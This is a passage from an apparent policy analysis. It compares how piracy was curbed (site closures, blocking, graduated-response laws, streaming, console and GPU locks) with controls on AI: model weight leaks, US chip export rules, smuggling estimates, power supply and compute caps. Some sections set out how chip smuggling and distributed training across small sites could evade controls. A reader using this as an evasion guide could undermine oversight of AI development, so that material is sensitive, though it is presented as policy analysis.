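How far this applies to AI depends on what the delay is meant to protect. A developer that wants to keep a commercial lead is in much the same position as a game publisher, because stolen weights lose value as competitors catch up. A government that wants to stop criminals from using a model in cyberattacks benefits from a twelve-week delay only if people use that time to fix the software those attacks would exploit. Publishers can look up how quickly their earlier games made money, but nobody has comparable figures for how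 long these fixes would take.

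## What reduced piracy once copies were circulating

Once an unlocked film or song is on the internet, nobody can take it back. But people will use a pirated copy only if they can find one, trust that it is safe to open and prefer it to paying. Publishers and governments have tried to influence all three conditions, and economists have measured some of the results.

### Closing the services that supplied copies

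Napster depended on a central index of the songs on its users' computers. According to Biddle and colleagues, a court made Napster first block certain searches, such as those for Metallica, and then police its whole network for copyrighted songs. As the index shrank, users left. Later programs such as Gnutella had no central index for a court to close. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half in the ten years after Napster's launch in 1999, according to *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020). Most studies reviewed in that paper found that piracy significantly reduced sales.

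The closure of Megaupload helped sellers more. People stored files there and shared links to them, and the site held about 25 million gigabytes, much of it pirated film. The US government shut it down in January 2012. For *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) obtained weekly figures for digital sales and rentals from three major film studios in 12 countries. In the month before the closure, nearly 17% of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with just under 2% in the United States. If the closure helped sales, it should have helped them more in Spain, and sales did rise more where Megaupload had been popular. Danaher and Smith estimate that the closure raised digital revenue by 6.5–8.5% over the next 18 weeks.

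The closure of the German site kino.to in June 2011 had much less effect. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me if You Can*, tracked the web browsing of 5,000 people each in Germany, France, Italy and the UK throughout that year. Kino.to had 79% of the German market for pirated video streaming, yet Germans' visits to piracy sites fell by only 4.5% relative to the other countries. Even kino.to users cut their visits to piracy sites by only 27%, because they moved to other ones. The researchers found little sign of Germans switching to legal services.

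After the closure, people who had never visited kino.to but clicked on a news story about it visited piracy sites about 35% more. Most of this increase came from stories that named alternative sites or suggested that streaming carried no legal risk. Over the next six months a new site, kinoX.to, took about a third of the market. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, an earlier version of the study, describes the fall in piracy as short-lived and warns that the market may be harder to police now that it is split among more sites.

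Danaher, Hersh and colleagues suggest that the two closures had such different effects because Megaupload stored the films themselves, while kino.to only listed links to films stored elsewhere. Anyone can copy a list of links, but replacing Megaupload meant finding 25 million gigabytes of storage and uploading everything again. The closure that worked better therefore removed a rival input, storage. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the closures affected different countries and one study measured revenue while the other measured visits.

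### Blocking many sites at once

A government that cannot close a foreign website can order domestic internet providers to block it. The films stay online, and users can get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

British courts ordered the main providers to block the Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. Danaher and colleagues used data from a company that pays people to let it monitor their browsing, including 24,620 people around the time of the 2014 block. Everyone faced the same block, but it mattered most to people who had often used the blocked sites, so the researchers compared how heavy and light users changed their behaviour. Several of the researchers later repeated the study in India and Brazil, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*.

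| Block | Sites blocked | Visits to legal services | Visits to other pirate sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2012 | 1 | No lasting change | Up |
| UK, 2013 | 19 | Up, by about as much as in 2014 | Down for file-storage sites, unclear for others |
| UK, 2014 | 53 | Up 7–12% | Down |
| India, 2019 | 380 | Up 8.1% | No significant increase |
| India, 2020 | 173 | Up 3.1% | No significant increase |
| Brazil, 2021 | 174 | Up 5.2% | Up |

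Danaher and colleagues think the number of sites matters because searching takes effort. Someone who loses one site probably knows another, but after losing dozens, they have to choose among unfamiliar sites that may carry malware, and a legal service starts to look easier.

The British study followed people for only three months after each block. Danaher told TorrentFreak that longer studies are difficult because the number of people a company can track continuously shrinks quickly as the period grows. An Italian study of more than two dozen sites supports the finding from kino.to that the effects fade.

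The Motion Picture Association, which campaigns for site blocking, has recently given about $1 million a year to the research centre at Carnegie Mellon University behind these blocking studies. Danaher says the centre works independently and guarantees that he can publish whatever he finds.

### Threatening the users

In 2009 France passed a law known as Hadopi, after the agency that enforced it. People caught sharing files received two warnings and could be taken to court after a third offence. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared weekly sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with those in five other European countries. French sales were 22–25% higher than the trend in the other countries predicted. They rose by 30% in genres with a lot of piracy, such as rap, and by 7% in genres with little, such as classical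 music. But by the study's stricter statistical test, the figure for rap could easily be due to chance.

The increase began in spring 2009, during the public debate and before the law took effect. The agency sent its first warnings in September 2010, and courts had punished nobody by the end of the study in May 2011. The international recording industry's trade body paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version.

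In *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates*, Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) doubt that fear of punishment caused the increase. They surveyed 2,000 French internet users in May 2012. About 22% used the file-sharing networks that Hadopi monitored, and 30% used illegal sources that it did not monitor. On average, respondents estimated a pirate's chance of being caught at 36%.

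People who thought the risk was higher did pirate slightly less. But the cause could run the other way, since pirates who have never been caught may conclude that the risk is low. To isolate the effect of perceived risk, Arnold and colleagues used some respondents' mistaken belief that Hadopi also monitored people who swapped files on USB sticks. This belief made people expect detection but had no obvious connection with whether they shared files online. The researchers found that perceived risk had no significant effect on whether people pirated or how often. This result depends on the belief having no other link to piracy, which is hard to prove.

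Arnold and colleagues suggest the threat of punishment might fail because people only get a warning the first time they are caught, so they lose nothing by starting. France had sent 2.4 million first warnings, but by December 2013 only 54 cases had led to legal action. People with many pirates among their friends also tended to move to sources that Hadopi did not monitor. Arnold and colleagues think the public education campaign around the law more likely explains the extra iTunes sales.

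In April 2009, a Swedish law suddenly increased the risk of being caught and punished for file sharing. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland. In the first six months, internet traffic fell by 16%, a sign that people were sharing fewer files, and music sales rose by 36%. Both effects then almost disappeared, probably because the authorities seldom enforced the law. An earlier version, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), found no significant effect on cinema ticket or DVD sales.

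Threats of this kind depend on scarce labour, because investigators and courts have to handle offenders one at a time. On 30 April 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the warning scheme broke European privacy law, according to its *Protecting copyright from piracy*. The agency that replaced Hadopi may still send the first two warnings, but it would need permission from a court or an independent authority to link the same person to pirated works a third time, which makes each case harder to bring.

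### Making the legal version more attractive

Biddle and colleagues predicted in 2002 that sellers would probably earn more from unprotected songs than from songs locked with DRM. The four major record labels later dropped DRM from their catalogues at different times, and Zhang (2018), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used those dates to estimate the effect on sales. Digital sales rose by about 10% overall and by about 30% for less popular albums, with no gain for the bestsellers. Zhang measured sales, so the result doesn't show how much piracy changed.

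Streaming services were more convenient than buying or pirating music. Aguiar and Waldfogel, in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, found that Spotify reduced both piracy and purchases. They estimated that every 137 streams replaced the sale of one track. At about $0.007 per stream, the industry received $0.96 for those streams, compared with the $0.82 it would have received for the sale. They concluded that streaming left the industry's revenue roughly unchanged. In the published version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (2017), they could not separate the effects of different streaming services.

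In France, Ivaldi, Nicolle and colleagues (2023) followed weekly sales of more than four million music products from 2014 to 2017. Streaming a track reduced its digital sales, but streaming an artist's music increased sales of the artist's CDs and other physical products, mainly in popular genres.

Many people had pirated music because pirated copies were free and easy to get. Cheap or advertising-funded streaming services met the same need without making files any harder to copy.

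### Keeping part of the product on a server

A streaming service sends the whole song or film to the customer, who can record it. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that in 2002 a $100 video-capture card was enough to record and share programmes from pay television.

The company that runs an online game can withhold much more from its customers. In *World of Warcraft*, for example, the customer's computer draws the pictures, but the company's servers keep track of the players and determine what happens to them. Someone who copies the program from a customer's disk still has no access to those servers.

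A seller that runs software on its own servers controls a rival good, the machines, and can turn away anyone who has not paid. Customers can easily share a password, but the server can refuse to let two people use it at once. Pirates have written their own server software for *World of Warcraft* and run unofficial versions of the game. But they need machines and enough players to make the game worth joining, and the company can sue the people who run the servers.

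How well a server protects a product from piracy depends on how much of the product's work it does. Selling software by subscription is not enough by itself. Since 2013 Adobe has released new versions of its image editor Photoshop only to subscribers, but most of the program still runs on the customer's computer, so crackers can remove the subscription check much as they removed earlier checks. For a hosted AI model, the developer's servers do nearly all of the work.

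### Whether the darknet argument proves too much

A commentator at the Progress & Freedom Foundation, an American think tank, objected that the Microsoft engineers' paper "simply proves too much", because locks are useful even though some people can break any lock. On this view, law and social pressure only need to keep the black market small enough for legal trade to thrive.

The blog Technology Liberation Front replied that stopping 90% of smuggled cocaine cuts consumption by about 90%, but that stopping 90% of uploaders only delays a song, because everyone who gets a copy can pass it on. Suppose s people upload a new song and the number of copies doubles every d hours. The time until N people have it is

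t = d × log₂(N/s)

The blog assumes that copies double every six hours and a million people want the song. With 1,000 uploaders, everyone has it after about 2.5 days. If locks and laws stop 99.5% of the uploaders, leaving five, it takes about 4.4 days, a delay of less than two days.

This is a good reply when at least a few people can break the lock immediately. But if nobody can, s is zero and the copying never starts, which is how Denuvo protected games for months. The formula also assumes that everyone who wants a copy can easily find one and will take it, and the studies of site blocking suggest that this is often false.

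Some defenders of the DMCA argued that its ban on breaking digital locks made pirate networks harder to use, even if it could not keep files off them. CITP's *DMCA, and Disrupting the Darknet*, a post on a Princeton University blog, rejects this because files on those networks have already lost their locks, so people who download them aren't breaking any. The post accepts that ordinary copyright lawsuits had some effect. A reader added that another part of the DMCA covers notices telling websites to take down pirated material. Danaher and colleagues' study of site blocking cites Reimers (2016), which found that takedown notices and removal from search results raised sales of the affected books by 15%.

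Business and personal software provides a longer record. Biddle and colleagues wrote in 2002 that people had broken every software copy-protection system in use up to then. Many people still paid for software. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), the industry's trade group, estimated that 35% of the software installed on the world's personal computers was unlicensed in 2005, 43% in 2009 and 37% in 2017. In 2017 the rate was 15% in the United States and 66% in China, so the world average also depends on where people are buying computers.

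These figures are rough. The BSA estimated how much software people had installed, subtracted the amount they had paid for, and counted the rest as pirated, so an error in either number changes the result. If the BSA counted 100 programs and 63 licences, it would report 37% piracy, but if only 95 programs were installed, the true rate would be 34%. The BSA also had an interest in making piracy look serious. The rate does not measure how many pirates would have paid if they could not copy.

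Even so, the estimates suggest that most installed software was licensed when cracked versions were widely available. Copy protection alone cannot explain this, since users could get around it by downloading a cracked version. Part of the explanation is that, as Biddle and colleagues noted, companies mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. The think tank was right that a black market can stay limited, but copy protection was probably not the main reason.

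### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Publishers care about total revenue, so they benefit whenever an ordinary pirate gives up. Among the 122 heaviest users of the sites that British providers blocked in 2014, average visits to all pirate sites fell from about 264 a month to about 78. A film studio would welcome that drop, even though these users still visited pirate sites more than twice a day.

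For AI, the value of such a reduction depends on the kind of harm. If criminals use a copied model for fraud, deterring most of them prevents most of the losses. If a single person could use it to start an epidemic, deterring 99 people out of 100 may not be enough, especially since the one who remains is likely to be the most determined.

Legal streaming also reduced piracy because it gave pirates what they wanted. A convenient hosted model may similarly draw harmless users away from a copied one, but it will not attract someone who wants help with an attack if the hosted model refuses such requests.

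Piracy is a better guide to what happens after a secret model's weights leak than to whether they will leak, because only a few companies hold them.

A pirated film plays on devices that people already own, but a large AI model needs expensive chips. A million people could download its weights, but perhaps only a few thousand could run it. Smaller models that run on an ordinary laptop are more like films in this respect.

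## Controls on chips, data centres and electric power

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. This is the biggest attempt so far to restrict a rival input to AI. Smugglers have evaded the controls for years, so the case can help test whether such restrictions lose effectiveness in proportion to the amount smuggled.

### Where the supply chain narrows

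Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the AI chips on the market, although some of its largest customers now have their own designs. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

A factory then prints the design on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest patterns. TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips for Nvidia and most of its competitors. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from idling. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all HBM.

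A country that wants its own AI chips has to replace all these suppliers, and the one it replaces last will limit its output. China's Huawei can design AI chips but cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. After that the memory shortage should ease, but Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

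The supply chain widens again once the chips leave the factory. ASML sells a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year, each about the size of a bus, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Nvidia sells millions of chips, several of which fit in a suitcase, to server makers, resellers and cloud companies worldwide, and any of these buyers can pass them on.

### How an export control works

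The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, scores each chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP). TPP is the chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

A company must apply to BIS for a licence to send a high-scoring chip to a restricted country, and so must anyone who later ships the chip on to such a country. The controls also cover chips made in Taiwan, because American law applies to foreign products that depend on American technology. BIS either judges an application on its merits or starts by presuming it will refuse. The control then depends on sellers checking their customers, officials inspecting data centres and prosecutors charging people who lie.

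BIS has tightened and loosened these rules. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, then lifted the restriction in July. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the more powerful H200, on conditions set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For example, an American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A further rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains it in a client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

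| Transaction | US rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips up to about the level of the H200, to China | Licence, decided case by case; sales to China may not exceed 50% of American sales of the same chip |
| More powerful chips, to China | Licence, presumed refused |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese company's offices or data centres abroad | Licence, presumed refused |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence, except for qualifying American companies |
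| Advanced chips for a data centre anywhere that provides more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence |

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provided more than this to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January, so the details may change. The new rule also formally scrapped a 2025 plan for worldwide licensing, which would have included a control on exports of model weights.

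### How chips get through

Much of the known smuggling relies on buyers who pretend to be the final customer. The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against three people who allegedly used false documents and showed inspectors dummy servers (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors say $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, which was sending them on to China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that a broker has pleaded guilty and that a co-founder of Supermicro denies the charges.

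Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Nobody has proved in court that the missing chips went to China.

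Other alleged routes ran through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, and through Taiwan, where prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company in October over servers worth more than $300 million. According to Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026), some of the chips reach buyers the United States has specifically barred, including universities.

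Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad without breaking any American rule. BIS had taken the view since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 9 million H100s were available to rent, out of the equivalent of roughly 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of the AI compute China uses.

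The owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer, which is impossible with a smuggled chip. But a company that trains a model on rented chips can copy the finished weights home before it loses access. The November rule may therefore prevent the next training run without recovering the weights from earlier ones.

Restrictions on new sales also leave existing stock in use. Before the 2025 ban, Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. The buyers kept these chips, just as Huawei kept the foreign memory it had stockpiled.

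Chinese import restrictions have recently limited licensed sales. The United States approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and similar chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason, but Beijing has restricted imports to make China less dependent on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

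### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. Because some chips are faster than others, it counts them in H100-equivalents, which are each chip's top speed divided by that of an H100. It estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

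Epoch reached this figure in two ways. One was to add up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch then assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, most likely about 25%. At 25%, the total would be four times as large, or about 1.1 million. But some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, so Epoch's simulations gave a median of about 530,000.

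The other method started from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise openly. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year, which might be from about 200 to 12,000. For example, 75 dealers who sell 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch then added an allowance for companies that do their own smuggling. This method gave a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

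The assumed detection rate matters most. Epoch based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities find 25–33% of cases. Stanev and Fetter used heroin seizure rates of 6–16% in their study of stolen nuclear material. Applying the heroin rates to chips would make the first estimate roughly one and a half to four times higher. Epoch prefers the fraud comparison because catching a smuggler once can lead investigators to years of earlier shipments, whereas drug seizure rates include only the drugs seized.

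Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch borrowed much of its dealer model from this work. The newsletter ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure for its estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025 together.

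Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is plausible for a single route, although not every server contains AI chips.

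The research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Large clusters draw about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s. That count is in the upper half of Epoch's range, but it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

### Whether the loss is proportional

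The share of the world's computing power that leaked to China is Epoch's estimates of the smuggled amount divided by the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. China had also obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal purchase or domestic production, so the smuggled share of its own supply is the smuggled amount divided by the sum of that amount and 1.2 million.

| | Low estimate | Median | High estimate |
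|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share of the world's AI compute | 1.5% | 3.3% | 8% |
| Share of China's AI compute, excluding rentals | 20% | 35% | 57% |

Smugglers moved chips for at least two years, probably undetected most of the time, yet they obtained less than a tenth of the world's AI compute. If they had instead leaked 3% of the copies of a file, everyone could have had it, because files can be copied.

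This result is partly true by definition, since a chip can be in only one place. But smuggling could have grown much larger than the legal market as dealers found customers and learned which routes worked. Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while worldwide sales of AI compute grew about 2.5 times a year. Smuggling therefore appears to have grown slightly faster than the market, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that its share rose.

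The loss looks much worse to a government trying to limit China's AI industry because, at the median estimate, smuggling increased China's chip supply by more than half. The prediction holds in the sense that each smuggled chip gave China one more chip, but a small share of the world's chips can be a large addition to one country's supply.

### Electric power

A data centre also needs a lot of electricity. An H100 and its share of the server use 1.25 kilowatts, about as much as an average American home. A site with 100,000 H100s needs 125 megawatts before cooling. One gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, would power 800,000 H100s.

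Before connecting a load of that size, the grid operator has to study whether its lines and power stations can carry it, and the developer often pays for upgrades. This can take years in crowded areas. The local authority must also approve the building and its backup generators. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines. Elon Musk's company xAI did this in Memphis in 2024, but it still needed turbines, fuel and air-pollution permits.

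Large data centres are hard to hide. Satellite images show the buildings, the electrical substation and the cooling equipment, and analysts can use these to estimate the power supply and hence the number of chips. Generating power on site does not help much with secrecy, since campaigners in Memphis photographed xAI's running turbines from the air with a thermal camera. However, satellite and aerial images do not show what the chips are computing.

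Small sites are much harder to find. The 760 H100s at the threshold of the new American rule draw about one megawatt, which is normal for a factory. All 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would need at most about 825 megawatts, less than a thousandth of China's average electricity demand, so they would not show up in national statistics either.

Power also differs from chips in who can withhold it. A few companies in friendly countries supply the machines and memory that advanced chips need, so the United States and its allies can deny these to China, but they cannot deny it electricity. A government can use electricity to limit AI only on its own territory, and developers may then move elsewhere. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and many developers built across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor instead.

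Some American towns and counties have paused new data centres, mostly because of worries about electricity bills, water and noise. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium, but Congress has not enacted one. A moratorium in one country would slow the growth of that country's computing power, but would not affect the chips already running there or new sites abroad.

### Limiting the size of training runs

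A limit on computing power could apply to everyone, including companies in the countries that make the chips. No treaty sets one, but some laws have used the size of a training run to decide which developers have extra duties. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

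The number of operations in a training run is

C = n × r × u × T

where n is the number of chips, r the top speed of each, u the fraction of that speed the developer achieves and T the time in seconds. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. If developers achieve 40% of this, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days and draws 40 megawatts. But 8,000 H100s could do the same work in a year with 10 megawatts. To enforce a cap on operations, inspectors would therefore have to watch smaller sites as well, and for longer.

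Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to monitor and control computing power. Cloud companies could report large training runs, and an international registry could record who owns each chip. Inspectors could monitor what kind of work a data centre does without seeing customers' data. Manufacturers could also limit how fast chips exchange data, to stop anyone from joining large numbers of them into one machine, or build other controls into the hardware. Some of these ideas still need basic research.

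A registry would miss chips that smugglers had already diverted. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in China could in principle carry out twenty simultaneous 90-day runs of 10²⁶ operations each. A leak of 3% could therefore defeat a treaty that depended on preventing every such run.

Many of these chips are scattered among different owners. One Chinese dealer told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. With 300 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 26 years. The large diversions in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases are more worrying, because a single buyer could have assembled a powerful cluster from the chips. Better training methods can make a given number of operations more dangerous, so any fixed cap would need revising.

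### Training spread over many sites

Developers could try to evade a cap by combining many small data centres, but chips training the same model must keep exchanging updates to its weights. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each. An update to all of them is 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If one step of training takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips are idle 94% of the time.

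If each site trains on its own for 500 steps between exchanges, the chips are idle only 3% of the time. The model may learn a little less from each step, because the sites' copies of it diverge between exchanges. Researchers have already trained smaller models this way. A run of 10²⁶ operations could use about 42 sites with 760 H100s each, with each site drawing only about a megawatt.

Spreading the chips out makes them harder to detect, but the developer still has to get 32,000 of them. Controls on the sale of chips therefore work better against this tactic than inspections that search for large buildings. The November rule partly addresses the tactic by counting together the chips in data centres that share work over a network. But BIS can do this only for sites it knows about, and a cloud company may not realise that customers in different places are working together.

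### Costs and dangers of controlling compute

Critics argue that export controls push China to build its own supply chain, after which the controls will have no effect. Beijing gave this argument some support by turning away H200 chips that it could have bought legally. But it did so after Washington had relaxed the rules, which suggests that relaxing them further would not persuade China to depend on Nvidia again. Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory also slow China's work on its own supply chain. Epoch forecasts that China will not close the gap by 2030 even if Huawei and the country's memory makers meet their targets.

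The disagreement about H200 sales is therefore mostly about how much they would help China in the meantime. IFP, an American think tank, noted that in December 2025 the H200's generation of chips still powered 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters of Nvidia-type chips. Selling such chips might slow Huawei by taking its customers, but it would give Chinese developers much of what the controls were meant to deny them.

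Controls also burden people who pose no danger. The five countries that now need licences have about 600 million inhabitants, and most of their companies have nothing to do with smuggling. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small amounts of computing power. The 760-chip threshold does this for remote access, but it does not exempt a Malaysian university that wants to buy a few advanced chips.

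Still, while chips are scarce, a chip that the Malaysian university cannot buy will go to another customer, whereas nobody gains when a harmless user is refused a copy of a file.

Chip controls create a danger of their own, because whoever decides where the chips go also decides who can build powerful AI. A group that controls most of the world's chips can lose a few per cent to smugglers and remain far ahead of everyone else. Chip controls are attractive for safety because they are durable, but that durability would also make their abuse hard to undo.

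Sastry and colleagues warn about this concentration of power. They suggest legal safeguards and regular reviews of which chips need control, and consider requiring several parties to agree before a large training run begins. Such arrangements might work under a treaty, but American export controls leave the decision to one government, and the November rule favours American companies. An American cloud company can generally bring advanced chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

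Computing power would be concentrated even without controls, because few companies can afford a gigawatt of chips. Rules that only make large projects visible, such as reporting requirements and a registry, add less to that concentration than rules on who may buy chips. But visibility rules would not stop a government or company that openly ignored them, so a state worried about a hostile rival will probably also want some power to withhold chips.

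## Locks built into hardware

Export controls mainly restrict sales, so they have little effect on a chip that a smuggler already has. A lock built into the chip could keep working after the sale, for example by preventing the chip from starting without a current licence.

A locked chip combines rival and non-rival inputs. The chip itself is rival, but the lock usually consists of software and secret keys, which people can copy. If one person publishes a way round the lock, everyone with the same model of chip can use it ("break once, break everywhere"). But the method doesn't create more chips. Suppose smugglers hold 50,000 of a million locked chips. A published break lets them run all 50,000, but anyone who wants more still has to obtain, power and house them. The break also works on the other 950,000 chips, so the loss could be larger if some lawful owners want to use theirs in forbidden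 ways.

### Dongles

A dongle is a small device that must be plugged into a computer for a particular program to run. Makers of expensive professional software have sold dongles since the early 1980s. Dongles are hard to copy, so crackers attacked the program instead. They either removed its check for the dongle or wrote software that imitated the dongle's replies. Either way, the result was a file that could be copied freely, so the shortage of dongles no longer limited who could run the program.

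The German company Steinberg protected its music program Cubase with dongles from 1989. In the mid-2000s a group called H2O released a copy of one version with an imitation dongle, but Steinberg didn't begin replacing dongles with online activation until 2022. Paying customers disliked dongles because anyone who lost one could no longer use the software. Autodesk removed the dongle from American copies of its drafting program AutoCAD in 1986, after buyers complained.

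Game consoles are a closer comparison for locked AI chips than dongles are. A dongle was a physical lock on software, which can be copied, whereas a lock on an AI chip protects the chip itself, which can't be downloaded.

### Two Microsoft consoles

A console runs only programs that carry its maker's digital signature, which stops owners from playing copied games. Microsoft's first Xbox went on sale in November 2001. Within months Andrew Huang, a graduate student at MIT, had read a secret key, shared by every Xbox, as it travelled between two of the console's chips. By mid-2002 people were selling small circuit boards that disabled the lock, and later methods needed only a modified saved game.

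The Xbox One's security held for more than twelve years after the console's release in November 2013. Microsoft designed it on the assumption that the owner was the attacker. It kept the keys inside the main chip and treated everything outside that chip, including the console's memory, as untrusted. Newer games and online play also required current system software, which limited the usefulness of a flaw in an old version.

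Attackers also had less reason to try. Hobbyists had broken into earlier consoles partly to run their own programs, which Microsoft allowed on the Xbox One from 2016 for a small fee. Pirates could often get the same games for ordinary computers.

In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen got past the lock on the original model by disturbing the chip's power supply at precise moments as it started. Microsoft can't fix the affected code in consoles it has already sold, because it is permanently built into the chip. But each owner has to open and modify their console to use the break, so it spreads more slowly than a file would.

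Nintendo had the same difficulty with its Switch console. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the permanent startup code of the console's main Nvidia chip. Nintendo could put corrected chips into new consoles, but more than 15 million people already had consoles with the flawed chip.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, miners, who earned the cryptocurrency Ethereum by running calculations, were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Nvidia responded with a limiter that cut a card's mining speed by about half when it detected the pattern of Ethereum mining. The card, its built-in software and the driver (the program that connects a card to the computer) checked one another to prevent people from bypassing the limiter by simply replacing one of them.

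| Date | Event | Mining speed on affected cards |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | First limited card goes on sale | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia accidentally releases a driver without the limiter | Up to 100% |
| May 2021 | Nvidia sells revised cards | About 50% |
| August 2021 | Mining software partly evades the limiter | About 70% |
| May 2022 | Mining software evades it completely | About 100% |

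The first version of Nvidia's mining limiter lasted less than three weeks before a faulty driver disabled it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners had already copied it. The limiter on the revised cards worked fully for about three months and partly for a year. Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limiter soon afterwards.

A miner's 1,000 revised cards at first produced as much as 500 cards without the lock, then as much as 700 after the partial break and 1,000 after the full one. The software that broke the lock could spread to every miner in a day, but a miner who wanted more than 1,000 cards' worth of output still had to buy another card.

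### Checking where a chip is

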